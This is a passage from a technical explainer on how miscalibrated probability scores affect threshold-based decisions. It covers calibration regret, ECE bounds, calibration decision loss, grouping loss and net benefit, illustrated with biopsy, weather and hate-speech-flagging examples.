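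This score overstates every risk, so it causes a loss whenever the threshold falls between a group's observed frequency and its stated probability. Those thresholds run from 4% to 5%, 8% to 15%, 22% to 30%, 40% to 60%, and 70% to 90%, which together cover 56 of the 100 percentage points on the scale. At any other threshold, recalibration would change the probabilities doctors see without changing their decisions.

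For the urologists whose thresholds run from 5% to 20%, the regret depends heavily on the exact threshold. It is about 0.006 at 10%, rises to 0.021 at 15%, which is a fifth of the net benefit available there, and drops to zero just above 15%. The drop is sudden only because all 250 patients in that group have a stated probability of exactly 0.15. A real score takes many different values, so its regret would rise and fall more gradually.

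### A high ECE without a loss

*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives an example in which the ECE is much worse but the miscalibration harms nobody making the decision in question. A forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain on half of all days and a 60% chance on the other half. It rains on 20% of the first set of days and 80% of the second. Every forecast is off by 20 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.2.

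Someone uses these forecasts to decide whether to take an umbrella. They get a payoff of 1 if they have it when it rains or leave it at home when it's dry, and 0 otherwise. Both mistakes are equally bad, so the threshold for taking it is a 50% chance of rain. They leave the umbrella at home when the forecast is 40%, take it when the forecast is 60%, and are right on 80% of days. Recalibration would change the 40% to 20% and the 60% to 80%, but they would still make the same decisions.

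A person who hates getting wet might take an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 30%. They would carry one every day with the original forecasts, but recalibrated forecasts would correctly lead them to leave it at home on half the days. Their calibration regret from using the original forecasts is 0.1/0.7 on each of those days, or about 0.07 averaged over all days. Hu and Wu note that the forecasts can cause losses in other decisions, and they propose the calibration decision loss (CDL) to measure the largest such loss.

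Any calibration error makes decisions worse at some threshold. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove this by placing the threshold halfway between the stated probability and the observed frequency. For the group with a stated probability of 0.30 and an observed frequency of 0.22, that threshold is 26%. A doctor who uses it biopsies patients who, on average, should not have a biopsy. So a score has zero regret at every threshold only if it is perfectly calibrated. But when a model has one well-understood use, often nobody uses the harmful threshold.

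Choosing between two scores by ECE can also mean choosing the worse one for a decision. Suppose a second score gives the same 1,000 patients perfectly calibrated probabilities, except that the 150 patients with an observed frequency of 0.22 get 0.18. Its ECE is 0.006, about a twelfth of the original score's. But at a threshold of 0.20, a doctor using it would not biopsy those 150 patients, and its net benefit is 0.080, slightly below the original score's 0.084. The difference is small because 0.22 is close to the threshold.

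*Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) proves that no weighting of the possible thresholds makes the ECE rank models in the same order as the average value of their decisions. The value of a set of yes-or-no decisions is a sum over patients, and each patient's contribution depends only on that patient's prediction and outcome. The ECE instead compares the average prediction with the average outcome within each group of patients, so raising one patient's stated probability can improve or worsen it, depending on who else is in the group.

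The same paper includes a test with real payoffs. A wind farm operator sells electricity a day ahead and pays a penalty if production differs from the bid, so it makes sense to bid only when the forecast is certain enough. Schneider and colleagues ranked forecasting models by several measures, including a version of the ECE for numerical forecasts, and compared each ranking with the payoffs. For the ECE, the median rank correlation was −0.24, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of −0.51 to 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. The measures the paper proposes as replacements did better, but their median was only 0.16 and their ranges also included zero. The test is decent evidence that the ECE is a poor guide to that decision, but it gives much weaker support for using the new measures instead.

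### What a low ECE rules out

A low ECE does offer some protection. For p and c to be on opposite sides of t, t has to lie between them, so the distance from c to t can't be greater than the distance from c to p. The regret for each case is therefore at most b + h times its calibration gap. Averaged over all cases, the gap is the ECE, which gives an upper limit:

calibration regret ≤ (b + h) × ECE

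Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) prove in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that when error costs add up to 1, the loss at any threshold t is at most the ECE. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that net benefit equals the event rate minus (expected cost of errors)/(1 − t). The loss in net benefit is therefore at most ECE/(1 − t).

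So a low enough ECE rules out a large loss, but the loss can also be small when ECE is high. For the invented score, the limit is 0.092 at a threshold of 20%, where the actual regret is zero. At 50% the limit is 0.147 and the regret is 0.024, and at 80% they are 0.368 and 0.040. The limit is loose because it assumes that every group crosses the threshold and that the threshold is right next to each group's stated probability. In the invented data, only one group at a time crosses.

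Rossellini and colleagues construct an example that comes close to the limit. Three quarters of cases get a probability just under 75%, say 74%, and all of them have the event. The rest get 76%, and none of them have it. A user with a threshold of 75% therefore acts on all the cases without the event and none of the cases with it. The ECE is 0.385, and the loss is 0.375 on the scale where error costs add up to 1. No sensible model ranks cases exactly backwards, but the example also shows how sensitive ECE is to small changes in predictions. If every case had received 75%, the score would have been perfectly calibrated, and moving each prediction by one percentage point raised the ECE from 0 to 0.385.

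The paper uses this to criticise another measure, the distance from calibration, which is how far the predictions are from the nearest perfectly calibrated set. A score can be very close to calibrated by this measure and still lead to terrible decisions. Here the distance is at most 0.01, even though a better reading of the score would avoid every error.

The guarantee from the ECE also weakens as the threshold approaches 1. With an ECE of 0.02, the limit is 0.022 at a threshold of 10% but 0.2 at a threshold of 90%. If a user accepts an AI's answer unchecked only when it is more than 90% likely to be right, an ECE of 0.02 guarantees only that their average loss from miscalibration is at most a fifth of what they save by not checking a correct answer. A loss of that size could still offset a large part of the benefit of using the AI.

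This weakening comes from the choice of units, since net benefit is measured in true positives. A clinic that counted in needless biopsies would divide by h instead of b, and the limit would be ECE/t, which is weakest at thresholds close to zero.

When the disease is rare, a low threshold can also make a small ECE misleading. Suppose 2% of people have colorectal cancer and a useless score gives everyone a probability of zero. Its ECE is 0.02, which looks excellent. With the values that Rothblum and Yona borrow, the threshold is about 1.1%, so everyone should get the intervention, for a net benefit of 0.009. A doctor who trusts the score treats no one and loses that entire benefit. The loss is within the limit of 0.02, but that limit equals the event rate, which is the highest net benefit any model could achieve. An ECE is therefore reassuring only if it is small compared with the event rate.

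The guarantee is also hard to use in practice because it applies to the true ECE, and researchers have only an estimate. Rossellini and colleagues argue that better estimation methods cannot fully solve this. When a score can take any value between 0 and 1, hardly any two cases share a stated probability, so the data provide little evidence about how often the outcome occurs at each one. Their alternative, the cutoff calibration error, uses ranges of the score. To calculate it, researchers add up the signed gaps between outcomes and stated probabilities within every possible range and divide each sum by the total number of cases. The error is the largest of these results, ignoring sign.

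Researchers can estimate the cutoff calibration error reliably. It also guarantees that, if the error penalties add up to 1, no recalibration that keeps patients in the same order can reduce the loss by more than twice its value. Considering only recalibrations that keep the order is reasonable because, as the paper points out, nobody would take an umbrella when the forecast chance of rain is between 20% and 50% but leave it at home when the chance is higher. For the invented score, the cutoff calibration error is 0.0735, the same as the ECE, because all the gaps have the same sign and none cancel. The guarantee is then twice as loose as the one from the ECE, but researchers can trust it with real data, where the true ECE is unknown.

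### A test on hate-speech detection

The regret formula is a theorem, but it uses the true calibration curve, which analysts have to estimate from a limited sample. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested whether these estimates are good enough to predict how much recalibration will help.

The researchers imagined a social network that uses a language model to flag hate speech. Missing a hateful post damages the platform's reputation, and flagging a harmless one means losing content and, eventually, users. They tested six existing models on 14 datasets. One model was built for Portuguese and another for Tamil mixed with other languages, so some models were a poor match for the posts they judged. The researchers repeated the analysis at 11 thresholds from 1% to 99%, each representing a platform that weighs the two errors differently, for a total of 924 combinations of model, dataset and threshold.

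For each combination, they sorted the posts by score into 15 groups of equal size and measured the share of hate speech in each. They put these shares into the formula to estimate the regret. Separately, they recalibrated the model with isotonic regression, which replaces the scores with the frequencies that best fit the data without ever decreasing as the score rises. They then measured how much the platform's average payoff improved.

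The estimated regret was almost equal to the actual gain from recalibration and explained 88% of its variation (r² = 0.88). The ECE and three related measures, including the maximum calibration error, predicted the gain poorly. This was true for all five recalibration methods in the study, including isotonic regression. Many badly calibrated models gained little because, at the threshold in question, their errors did not change which posts the platform would flag.

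The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ECE, because a model has only one ECE on a given dataset but 11 different gains, one for each threshold. No measure that ignores the threshold could have explained the differences among those gains. The researchers also calculated the regret estimate on the same posts they used to measure the gain, which gave the estimate an advantage. The result would be more convincing if the two had come from different posts. The 14 datasets also overlap, since some combine others. Even so, the test shows that 15 groups are enough to make the formula useful on real data, and that a team that knows its threshold has little reason to consult the ECE.

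The study also found that miscalibration was less likely to cause regret when the threshold was close to the event rate. This is probably because many models make predictions that are too extreme, and they often switch from understating low risks to overstating high ones near the event rate. If the threshold is there too, the stated and true probabilities are usually on the same side of it, even when they are far apart. The invented score follows the same pattern, although it overstates every risk. Its event rate is 17.3%, and it causes no regret at any threshold from just above 15% to 22%.

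### When capacity is fixed

So far, the clinic has been free to biopsy as many patients as it likes. Sometimes it can treat only a fixed number, k, and takes the k patients with the highest scores. Then neither the threshold nor calibration affects the decision.

Flores and colleagues show this with a little algebra. Suppose the clinic treats exactly k patients and P patients in all have the disease. If TP of those treated have it, there are k − TP false positives and P − TP missed cases. Let a false positive cost t and a missed case cost 1 − t. The total cost is:

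t × (k − TP) + (1 − t) × (P − TP) = t × k + (1 − t) × P − TP

Only the number of true positives (TP) depends on the model, so the best model is the one that puts the most patients with the disease in its top k, regardless of how bad each kind of error is.

Suppose the clinic can do only 200 biopsies for the 1,000 invented patients. It selects the 80 with a stated probability of 0.90 and the 120 with 0.60, and finds 104 cancers. Recalibrating those probabilities to 0.70 and 0.40, or dividing every prediction by ten, would select the same 200 people. Any recalibration that keeps the patients in the same order leaves the result unchanged. Isotonic regression can be a partial exception, because it sometimes gives the same probability to patients who had different scores. If such a tie falls at the cut-off, the original score is the obvious way to break it.

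The ECE therefore doesn't help choose a model for this purpose. Schneider and colleagues prove that it cannot rank models by the share of positives in their top k, and the same is true of the Brier score and accuracy. These measures take every case into account, so they also reflect changes among patients who are nowhere near being selected.

Calibration matters again if the clinic can leave places unused. Suppose it can do up to 300 biopsies and its threshold is 25%. By the stated probabilities, 350 patients qualify, so it fills all 300 places, and 100 of them go to the group with a stated probability of 0.30. Only 22% of that group have cancer. With recalibrated probabilities, 200 patients would qualify and the clinic would leave 100 places empty, raising its net benefit from 0.068 to 0.072. With a maximum of 200 biopsies, recalibration would make no difference.

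Hospitals can often add capacity when they run short. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, study a hypothetical model for admitting patients to intensive care when, for example, only three beds are available. The shortage reduces the net benefit the hospital can achieve. It can recover some of this by converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk, but a false positive in a converted bed does more harm, so those beds need a higher risk threshold. The hospital can fill the three ordinary beds knowing only which patients are at the highest risk, but to decide whether to convert another bed, it needs to know how high the next patient's risk is.

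Calibration also matters when the number of places is fixed but patients' scores come from different models. Suppose two hospitals share one intensive care bed. The first hospital's model gives its patient a 60% risk, but only 40% of patients with that score go on to need intensive care. The second hospital's model is well calibrated and gives its patient a 50% risk. The first hospital's patient gets the bed if the hospitals compare the stated figures, but the second hospital's patient gets it if they recalibrate first.

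## When the threshold is unknown or differs between users

A urology clinic can choose its threshold and check whether the score's errors matter there. The developer of an AI assistant usually can't, because the same answer, with a stated confidence of 80%, may go to a student who accepts anything more likely right than wrong and to a pharmacist who checks everything below 99%. A user makes a worse decision only if their threshold falls between the stated confidence and the true success rate, but with enough users, at least one threshold will fall in that range.

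Part of the general case for calibration holds again when the threshold is unknown or differs between users. Decision theorists make this case using swap regret, which is how much better a person would have done by applying a fixed rule to their past choices, such as checking every answer they had accepted. Hu and Wu credit Foster and Vohra with showing that a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if nobody who trusts its probabilities has any swap regret, in any decision. Users can therefore take a calibrated assistant's probabilities at face value, even if its developer doesn't know their thresholds.

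### The calibration decision loss

No real system is perfectly calibrated, so Hu and Wu define the calibration decision loss (CDL), which measures how much harm a given pattern of miscalibration could do.

The first step is to take one decision, with a payoff for each combination of action and outcome. A user who trusts the stated probabilities always picks the action with the highest expected payoff. The user then chooses again, using the observed frequencies instead of the stated probabilities. The loss for this decision is how much the average payoff rises as a result. With two actions, this loss is the calibration regret at the user's threshold.

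The second step takes the largest such loss over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1, including those with more than two actions. The payoff limits only set the scale, since doubling every payoff would double the loss.

With two actions, these limits mean that neither b nor h can exceed 1. The largest possible loss for a case on the wrong side of the threshold is then:

|c(p) − t| / max(t, 1 − t)

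Up to a threshold of 50%, this equals the loss in net benefit. Above 50%, it is smaller than that loss, because b is fixed at 1 in net benefit while h can grow without limit.

For the 1,000 invented cases, the worst single threshold is 60%. The 120 patients with a stated probability of 0.60 each lose 0.20/0.60, which is 0.040 when averaged over all patients. A decision with three options can do slightly more harm:

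| Option | Payoff with cancer | Payoff without cancer | Chosen when the stated probability is |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 1 | below 15% |
| Limited treatment | 17/45 (0.38) | 14/15 (0.93) | from 15% to just under 60% |
| Full treatment | 1 | 0 | 60% or higher |

A doctor with these payoffs gives limited treatment to the 250 patients scored 0.15, although only 8% of them have cancer and no treatment would be better. The doctor also gives full treatment to the 120 patients scored 0.60, when limited treatment would be better. The average loss is 0.045. No other decision with payoffs between 0 and 1 has a larger average loss, so 0.045 is the score's CDL.

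Hu and Wu prove that the CDL is at most twice the largest loss at any single threshold. Developers can therefore calculate the loss at each threshold and double the highest value to get an upper limit, here 0.080, without searching through every possible decision.

### What the ECE reveals about the worst case

Hu and Wu also prove that the ECE limits the CDL from both sides:

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE

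The upper limit extends the earlier guarantee for two actions to decisions with any number of actions. If the true ECE is 0.01, nobody can lose more than 0.02 on average through miscalibration. The lower limit is much weaker, because an ECE of 0.1 implies only that someone could lose 0.01. The invented score has an ECE of 0.0735, so its limits are 0.005 and 0.147.

The CDL's position between these bounds depends largely on whether the errors are concentrated at one point on the probability scale. Hu and Wu give an example of each case. Suppose an event always happens and the system always gives it a probability of 99%. The ECE is 0.01, and the CDL is roughly the same, because a user with a threshold just above 99% is wrong every time. Now suppose 10,000 forecasts fall into 100 equal groups, spread evenly over the scale, and every forecast is one percentage point too high. The ECE is still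 0.01, but the CDL is at most 0.0008. Any given threshold falls between the forecast and the true frequency in only about one group in a hundred, so most of the errors don't change a given user's decisions.

An assistant that states 90% confidence for nearly every answer is closer to the first example, so its ECE would be a fair guide to the worst loss. For a system that uses the whole scale, the ECE can greatly overstate that loss.

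### U-calibration

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) proposes a weaker requirement. The U-calibration error is the most that a user who ignores the forecasts and uses the event rate every time could gain over one who trusts them, in any decision with bounded payoffs. If the error is zero, no user would do better by using the event rate instead, so the decision curve never drops below the curves for acting on everyone or acting on no one.

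Forecasters can meet this weaker requirement faster. Kleinberg and colleagues consider forecasts made one at a time, with no assumptions about how the events arise. Their algorithm's total U-calibration error grows no faster than the square root of the number of forecasts. No algorithm can guarantee this rate for ordinary calibration error.

But a predictor can have no U-calibration error and still be badly miscalibrated. In an example adapted from Hu and Wu, an AI assistant gets half its answers right, and states 75% confidence in every right answer and 25% in every wrong one. A user who accepts only answers with confidence above 80% checks all of them, as they would if the assistant always stated 50%, so trusting it does them no harm. But because its confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, recalibration would let the user accept half the answers unchecked. The assistant's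 U-calibration error is zero, but its CDL is 0.25.

U-calibration shows whether an assistant's probabilities are safe to use in place of a default, while the CDL measures how much someone could gain from recalibrating them.

### Estimating the loss from a sample

The CDL has the same practical weakness as the ECE, because it depends on the true frequency at each stated probability. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* gives the example of a perfectly calibrated system whose probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. In any sample, each probability occurs only once, so its observed frequency is either 0 or 1. With hindsight, a user could replace every probability with the actual outcome, so the CDL calculated from the sample is at least 1/9 however large the sample is, even though the true value is zero. The difficulty largely disappears if a system states only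 a few distinct values, such as multiples of 10%, and uses each often.

One solution is to limit how users may reinterpret the score. The cutoff calibration error of Rossellini and colleagues allows only reinterpretations that keep cases in the same order. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) studies other restrictions and finds that the loss remains hard to estimate even if reinterpretation can never move two probabilities further apart. But for families of reinterpretations that are simple enough to learn from data, a single recalibration does about as well for every decision as the best member of the family, which helps a developer who doesn't know what the users will decide.

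Another approach, the smooth calibration error, weights the errors by a function that changes only gradually along the probability scale, so opposite errors at neighbouring probabilities largely cancel. It is easy to estimate but, like the distance from calibration, it can be tiny even when the forecasts lead to terrible decisions. In an example from *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025), a forecaster gives a 50.01% chance of rain on days that all stay dry and 49.99% on days that all turn out wet. Hartline, Wu and Yang look for a way to repair such forecasts.

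They fix this by adding random noise to each probability before anyone sees it. The two forecasts become almost indistinguishable, so it rains about half the time whether the noisy number is above or below 50%. If the original forecasts are a distance ε from perfect calibration, the noisy ones have an ECE and a CDL of at most the order of √ε. Hartline and colleagues prove that no method of adjusting each forecast can guarantee a better order. A distance of 0.0001 therefore only guarantees a loss of at most the order of 0.01, so the smooth error must be tiny to guarantee a small loss for users with a sharp threshold.

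*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* instead rounds each probability randomly up or down to a point on a grid. Its measure, the soft-binned CDL, approximates the CDL of the rounded values. A coarse grid makes estimation easier but loses detail, so the measure uses the spacing that balances the two. Users who round in the same way before deciding lose at most four times the measured value. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, compared with the cube root for an ECE calculated in groups. A million cases would therefore give errors of about 0.001 and 0.01, respectively.

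The paper's simulations support the new measure less strongly than its theorems do. In samples of 1,000 cases from a nearly calibrated model, the soft-binned CDL averaged 0.016 with a standard deviation of 0.003, and the grouped ECE averaged 0.043 with a standard deviation of 0.011. Part of that difference in spread arises because the CDL gives smaller numbers. In a less well calibrated setting, the figures were 0.036 ± 0.006 and 0.117 ± 0.015, so the ECE varied less in proportion to its size. When the researchers inverted a model's predictions, the ECE tracked the actual loss at a threshold of 35% closely, the soft-binned CDL tracked it moderately well, and the cutoff calibration error did not track it.

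*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) introduces another such measure, rankECE, and proves that it, too, can be estimated reliably and gives guarantees about decisions.

### Averaging over thresholds

The worst-case loss may be that of one very unusual user, so a developer who cares about users as a group might prefer the average loss. The Brier score is already such an average, for one particular distribution of user thresholds.

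Suppose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and for a user with threshold t a missed event costs 2(1 − t) and a false alarm costs 2t. Take a patient who has cancer and a stated probability of p. Every user with a threshold above p misses the cancer, and adding up their costs gives:

∫ 2(1 − t) dt from p to 1 = (1 − p)²

For a patient without cancer, the users with thresholds below p act needlessly, and their losses add up to p², the squared error that the Brier score averages over patients.

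Millard and Flach (2025), in *Evaluating classification performance across operating contexts*, compare decision curves with Brier curves, which plot this cost at each threshold before any averaging. The area under a Brier curve is the Brier score. The cost at each threshold, called the Brier loss, is twice the expected cost of errors in the formula for net benefit from Flores and colleagues, so the two curves always favour the same model at a given threshold. But they can differ in how large a model's advantage looks from one threshold to another. In one of Millard and Flach's examples, a model finds ten more events per 100 cases than its rival at a threshold of 10%, and avoids ten more false alarms per 100 cases at 90%. Its advantage in Brier loss is 0.18 at both thresholds, but its advantage in net benefit is 0.1 at the first and 0.9 at the second.

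Millard and Flach conclude that differences in Brier loss are comparable across thresholds and differences in net benefit are not. This holds if all users have the same total at stake, since Brier curves make the harms assigned to the two types of error add up to 2. Real users also differ in how much they have at stake. *The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2026) describes two equally large groups of patients, one with a threshold of 10% for whom treatment hardly matters either way, and one with a threshold of 11% for whom it is a matter of life and death. An average that counts both groups equally is of little use in choosing a single model for them.

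The same objection applies to earlier proposals, such as Talluri and Shete's, that average net benefit over the distribution of thresholds. Net benefit sets the value of a true positive at 1 for everyone, so averaging it assumes that all patients gain equally from being treated correctly. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues replace it with the continuous net benefit:

∫ w(t) × (TP/t − FP/(1 − t)) dt

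Here TP and FP are shares of all patients, and the weight w(t) is bh/(b + h), where b and h are the benefit and harm at that threshold. Since t = h/(b + h), w(t)/t equals b and w(t)/(1 − t) equals h, so the formula adds up b × TP − h × FP over all the decisions. If the thresholds belong to different patients instead of different treatments, the weight also includes the share of patients at each threshold.

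Familiar measures correspond to particular weights. Putting all the weight on one threshold gives ordinary net benefit, apart from its scale. Weighting each threshold t by t(1 − t) ranks models in the same order as the Brier score, and weighting all thresholds equally ranks them by log-likelihood, which logistic regression maximises.

The measure suits graded decisions. A doctor who sees a patient's cardiovascular risk may recommend exercise at a fairly low risk, schedule more check-ups as it rises and prescribe statins at 10%. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tested four ways of selecting patients on data from the Framingham Heart Study. For all interventions other than statins, they gave the most weight to thresholds just below 10%. Their full model scored 8.3 true positives per 100 people, and a version that showed doctors only "high risk" or "low risk" scored 8.2. The exact probabilities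 added almost nothing, probably because the relevant thresholds were too close together. Weighting the thresholds from 5% to 10% equally didn't change the models' ranking, so this example doesn't show that careful weighting changes the choice of model.

Averages also hide how individual users fare. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that forecasts optimised for a single score, such as the Brier score, cannot guarantee a good result for everyone. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues recommend using their measure alongside decision curves, never in place of them. Millard and Flach suggest plotting a second line with the decision curve to show the net benefit at each threshold when the best cut-off is used. The gap between the two lines shows what recalibration could gain for each kind of user. In a small sample, the gap will look too large because the cut-offs are chosen with hindsight.

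### Thresholds that nobody uses

A worst case or an average can also depend mostly on thresholds that no user has. Flores and colleagues attribute this criticism of the Brier score to Assel and colleagues (2017). For the invented score, about 78% of what miscalibration adds to the Brier score comes from thresholds above 40%, and only 12% comes from the 5% to 20% range that urologists might use for a prostate biopsy.

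This could lead a developer to fix the wrong errors. Correcting the stated probabilities of 0.60 and 0.90 would improve the Brier score by 0.008 but wouldn't change any decision made by urologists in that range. Correcting the 0.15 would improve the score by only 0.001 but would spare some of their patients a needless biopsy. The CDL has the same problem, since most of the 0.045 comes from a cut-off of 60%.

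Flores and colleagues answer the criticism by averaging only over a stated range of thresholds. They derive versions of the Brier score and the log loss that do this, and provide software to calculate them. A developer can also look for the worst case only within a stated range. Between 5% and 20%, the invented score's largest loss at a single threshold is 0.021, at 15%, which is about half of its largest loss over the whole scale.

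This works well for a biopsy model, where doctors can agree on a range before anyone tests the model. It helps less with a general-purpose assistant. A range that includes both the student and the pharmacist runs from 50% to 99%, so errors almost anywhere in the upper half of the scale could affect someone. Narrowing the range would leave out real users, and weighting it requires knowing what each user stands to lose. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues accept that their measure loses its clinical meaning if nobody can roughly estimate the weights. Good calibration across the whole range is therefore the safer aim for an assistant with unknown users, even though many of the corrections will not change a given user's decisions.

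## What a well-calibrated score can still lack

A score that is calibrated across the whole scale is safe for users with any threshold but may be of little use. Suppose a model gives each of the 1,000 invented patients the event rate, 17.3%. It is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is zero. A doctor whose threshold is below 17.3% biopsies everyone, and a doctor with a higher threshold biopsies no one. The model's net benefit therefore equals that of the better default strategy at every threshold. At 20% its net benefit is 0, compared with 0.084 for the original score, whose ECE is 0.0735. It beats the original score only where that score does harm, such as at a threshold of 60%.

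Resolution is the average squared difference between the event frequency in each group and the overall event rate. It is 0.038 for the original score and zero for the constant model. Higher resolution improves the Brier score, but recalibration can't increase it.

### Two calibrated systems with equal resolution

Even calibration and resolution together don't determine which system is more useful. Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, compare two hypothetical systems that estimate the probability that a blood cell is a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. Half of the cells are blasts. For 600 cells, the systems would give these results:

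| System | Stated probability | Cells | Blasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100 | 0 |
| A | 50% | 400 | 200 |
| A | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| B | 21.1% | 300 | 63 |
| B | 78.9% | 300 | 237 |

Both systems are perfectly calibrated and have a resolution of 1/12. In the paper's measure of value, acting on a blast gains 1 − t and acting on any other cell loses t, where t is the threshold. This equals net benefit multiplied by 1 − t. At a threshold of 1/4, A is worth 0.292 and B 0.269. At 1/2, A is worth 0.083 and B 0.144.

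A doctor with the lower threshold who uses A acts on 500 cells and catches every blast, but has 200 false alarms. With B, the doctor acts on 300 cells and has 63 false alarms, but misses 63 blasts. A missed blast is three times as bad as a false alarm at this threshold, so A is better. At a threshold of 1/2, the two errors are equally bad. A then doesn't help the doctor decide about the 400 cells at 50%, and 200 decisions based on it are wrong, compared with about 127 for B.

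B is the better system at thresholds between about 32% and 68%, and A is better at lower and higher ones. The usual summary measures barely differ, with a Brier score of 0.167 for both systems and an AUC of 0.778 for A and 0.789 for B. A developer who chose B for its slightly higher AUC would give doctors with a threshold of 25% the worse system.

### When one system is better for every user

Sometimes one system is at least as good as another whatever the user's threshold. In 1951, David Blackwell worked out the condition for this, which applies to systems that predict the same event in the same population and are calibrated or have been recalibrated. One system is at least as good as the other for every decision if its probabilities are a mean-preserving spread of the other's. This means they could result from taking groups of cases to which the other system gives the same probability and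 splitting them into parts with higher and lower probabilities, without changing each group's average.

Suppose a blood marker divides the 150 invented patients with an observed frequency of 22% in half. Three of the 75 patients without the marker have cancer (4%), as do 30 of the 75 with it (40%). A recalibrated score that ignores the marker gives all 150 patients 22%, while one that uses it gives them 4% or 40%, so the second score is a spread of the first. Doctors with thresholds between 4% and 40% make better decisions with the second score, and other doctors make the same decisions as before.

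An analyst can check whether Blackwell's condition holds by comparing the two systems' net benefit at every threshold. If one system's net benefit is never lower than the other's, that system is at least as good for every decision about the event, including decisions with more than two options. Comparing yes-or-no decisions is enough because the value of any more complicated decision is a weighted sum of the values of yes-or-no decisions at different thresholds, plus a term that depends only on the event rate.

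The constant model is at the bottom of this ordering, since every calibrated system is a spread of it. A system that gives only 0% or 100% and is always right is at the top. Many pairs in between cannot be ranked. The curves for A and B cross, so which is better depends on who will use them. Hegeman and colleagues consider this the correct conclusion, because the value of a diagnosis depends on the threshold for treatment. In a small sample, two curves can also cross by chance.

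### Grouping loss and grouping regret

A score that gives all 150 of those patients a 22% risk is calibrated, but it is off by 18 percentage points for each of them. The grouping loss at a score is the variance of the true risks among the cases that receive that score, which in this example is 0.18², or 0.0324. "True risk" here means the best probability anyone could calculate from the model's inputs, so grouping loss measures information available to the model but missing from its score.

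*Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) reports that researchers often confuse calibrated scores with true individual probabilities, sometimes when defining calibration.

At a threshold of 20%, a doctor who sees only the score of 22% biopsies all 150 patients. A doctor who also knew each patient's marker status would biopsy only the 75 who have the marker. The other 75 biopsies find three cancers and are needless for 72 patients. At this threshold, a needless biopsy does a quarter as much harm as finding a cancer does good, so these 75 biopsies do a net harm equal to missing 15 cancers. That lowers net benefit by 0.015 over the 1,000 patients. The calibration regret at this threshold is zero, so recalibrating the score cannot recover any of this loss.

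Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this the grouping regret, and show that the two kinds of loss add up:

total regret = calibration regret + grouping regret

The total regret is what a doctor loses by acting on the stated probabilities instead of the true risks. At a threshold of 25%, the original score has both kinds of regret. It gives these patients a probability of 30%, so the doctor biopsies all of them, for a calibration regret of 0.006. After recalibration to 22%, the doctor biopsies none of them and misses the 75 patients with a 40% risk, for a grouping regret of 0.015. The total regret from this group is 0.021.

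### Why grouping loss matters most near the threshold

The grouping loss alone doesn't determine the grouping regret, because risks with the same variance can be on either side of the threshold. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore derived a lower and an upper limit. Write GL for the grouping loss of a group of patients with the same score, and c for their observed event frequency. The lower limit is:

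(b + h) × (GL − V), or zero if GL is smaller than V

V is the largest variance that could be harmless. It equals (1 − c) × (c − t) if c is above the threshold and c × (t − c) if it is below. For example, a group with an average risk of 22% might have 97.5% of its patients at a risk of 20% and 2.5% at 100%. Their risks vary, but a doctor with a threshold of 20% is right to biopsy them all. The group's variance is 0.0156, which equals V. If it were any larger, some patients would have to be on the other side of the threshold from the average.

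The upper limit is:

½ × (b + h) × (√(GL + (c − t)²) − |c − t|)

The table applies both limits to the 150 patients, half at 4% and half at 40%. The sum b + h is 1 throughout, to keep the thresholds comparable.

| Threshold | Lower limit | Actual grouping regret per patient | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.005 | 0.039 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.030 | 0.048 |
| 20% | 0.017 | 0.080 | 0.081 |
| 22% | 0.032 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
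| 35% | 0.004 | 0.025 | 0.046 |

The regret is largest when the threshold equals the group's average risk of 22%. V is then zero, so any variation in risk causes some loss, and the upper limit reaches its maximum of half the square root of the grouping loss. When the threshold is further from the average, a patient's risk has to differ more from the average before the decision for that patient is wrong. At a threshold of 5%, the decision is wrong for the patients with a 4% risk, but their risk is only one percentage point below the threshold.

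Calibration regret, by contrast, is close to zero when the observed frequency is close to the decision threshold. Recalibration therefore improves decisions least in the groups where grouping loss harms them most. In these groups, the patients' average risk is close to the threshold, although each patient's own risk may be far from it.

### Beyond recalibration

Nobody can observe a patient's true risk, only whether the patient turned out to have cancer. *Beyond Calibration* therefore divides cases with similar scores into regions according to their other features and compares how often the event occurs in each. If patients with a score of 70% have cancer 60% of the time in one region and 80% in another, the score must have some grouping loss. This comparison gives a minimum estimate of the loss, since risks can also vary within a region. With this method, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux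 found grouping loss in widely used image and language models, particularly on data unlike their training data.

In the hate-speech study, Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested whether reducing grouping loss is worth the effort. They tried five recalibration methods, as well as fine-tuning and stacking. Fine-tuning retrained the last layer of each language model on the new posts, while stacking trained a second model on the first model's output and its internal representation of each post.

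Isotonic regression improved the platform's payoff more than the other four recalibration methods, including two recent and more elaborate ones, and was at least ten times faster. Fine-tuning and stacking improved the payoff further, but one version of stacking, which used boosted decision trees, took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression. Because isotonic regression takes so little time, a platform may still be able to run this version of stacking once, but repeating it for every model and every new set of posts could be impractical.

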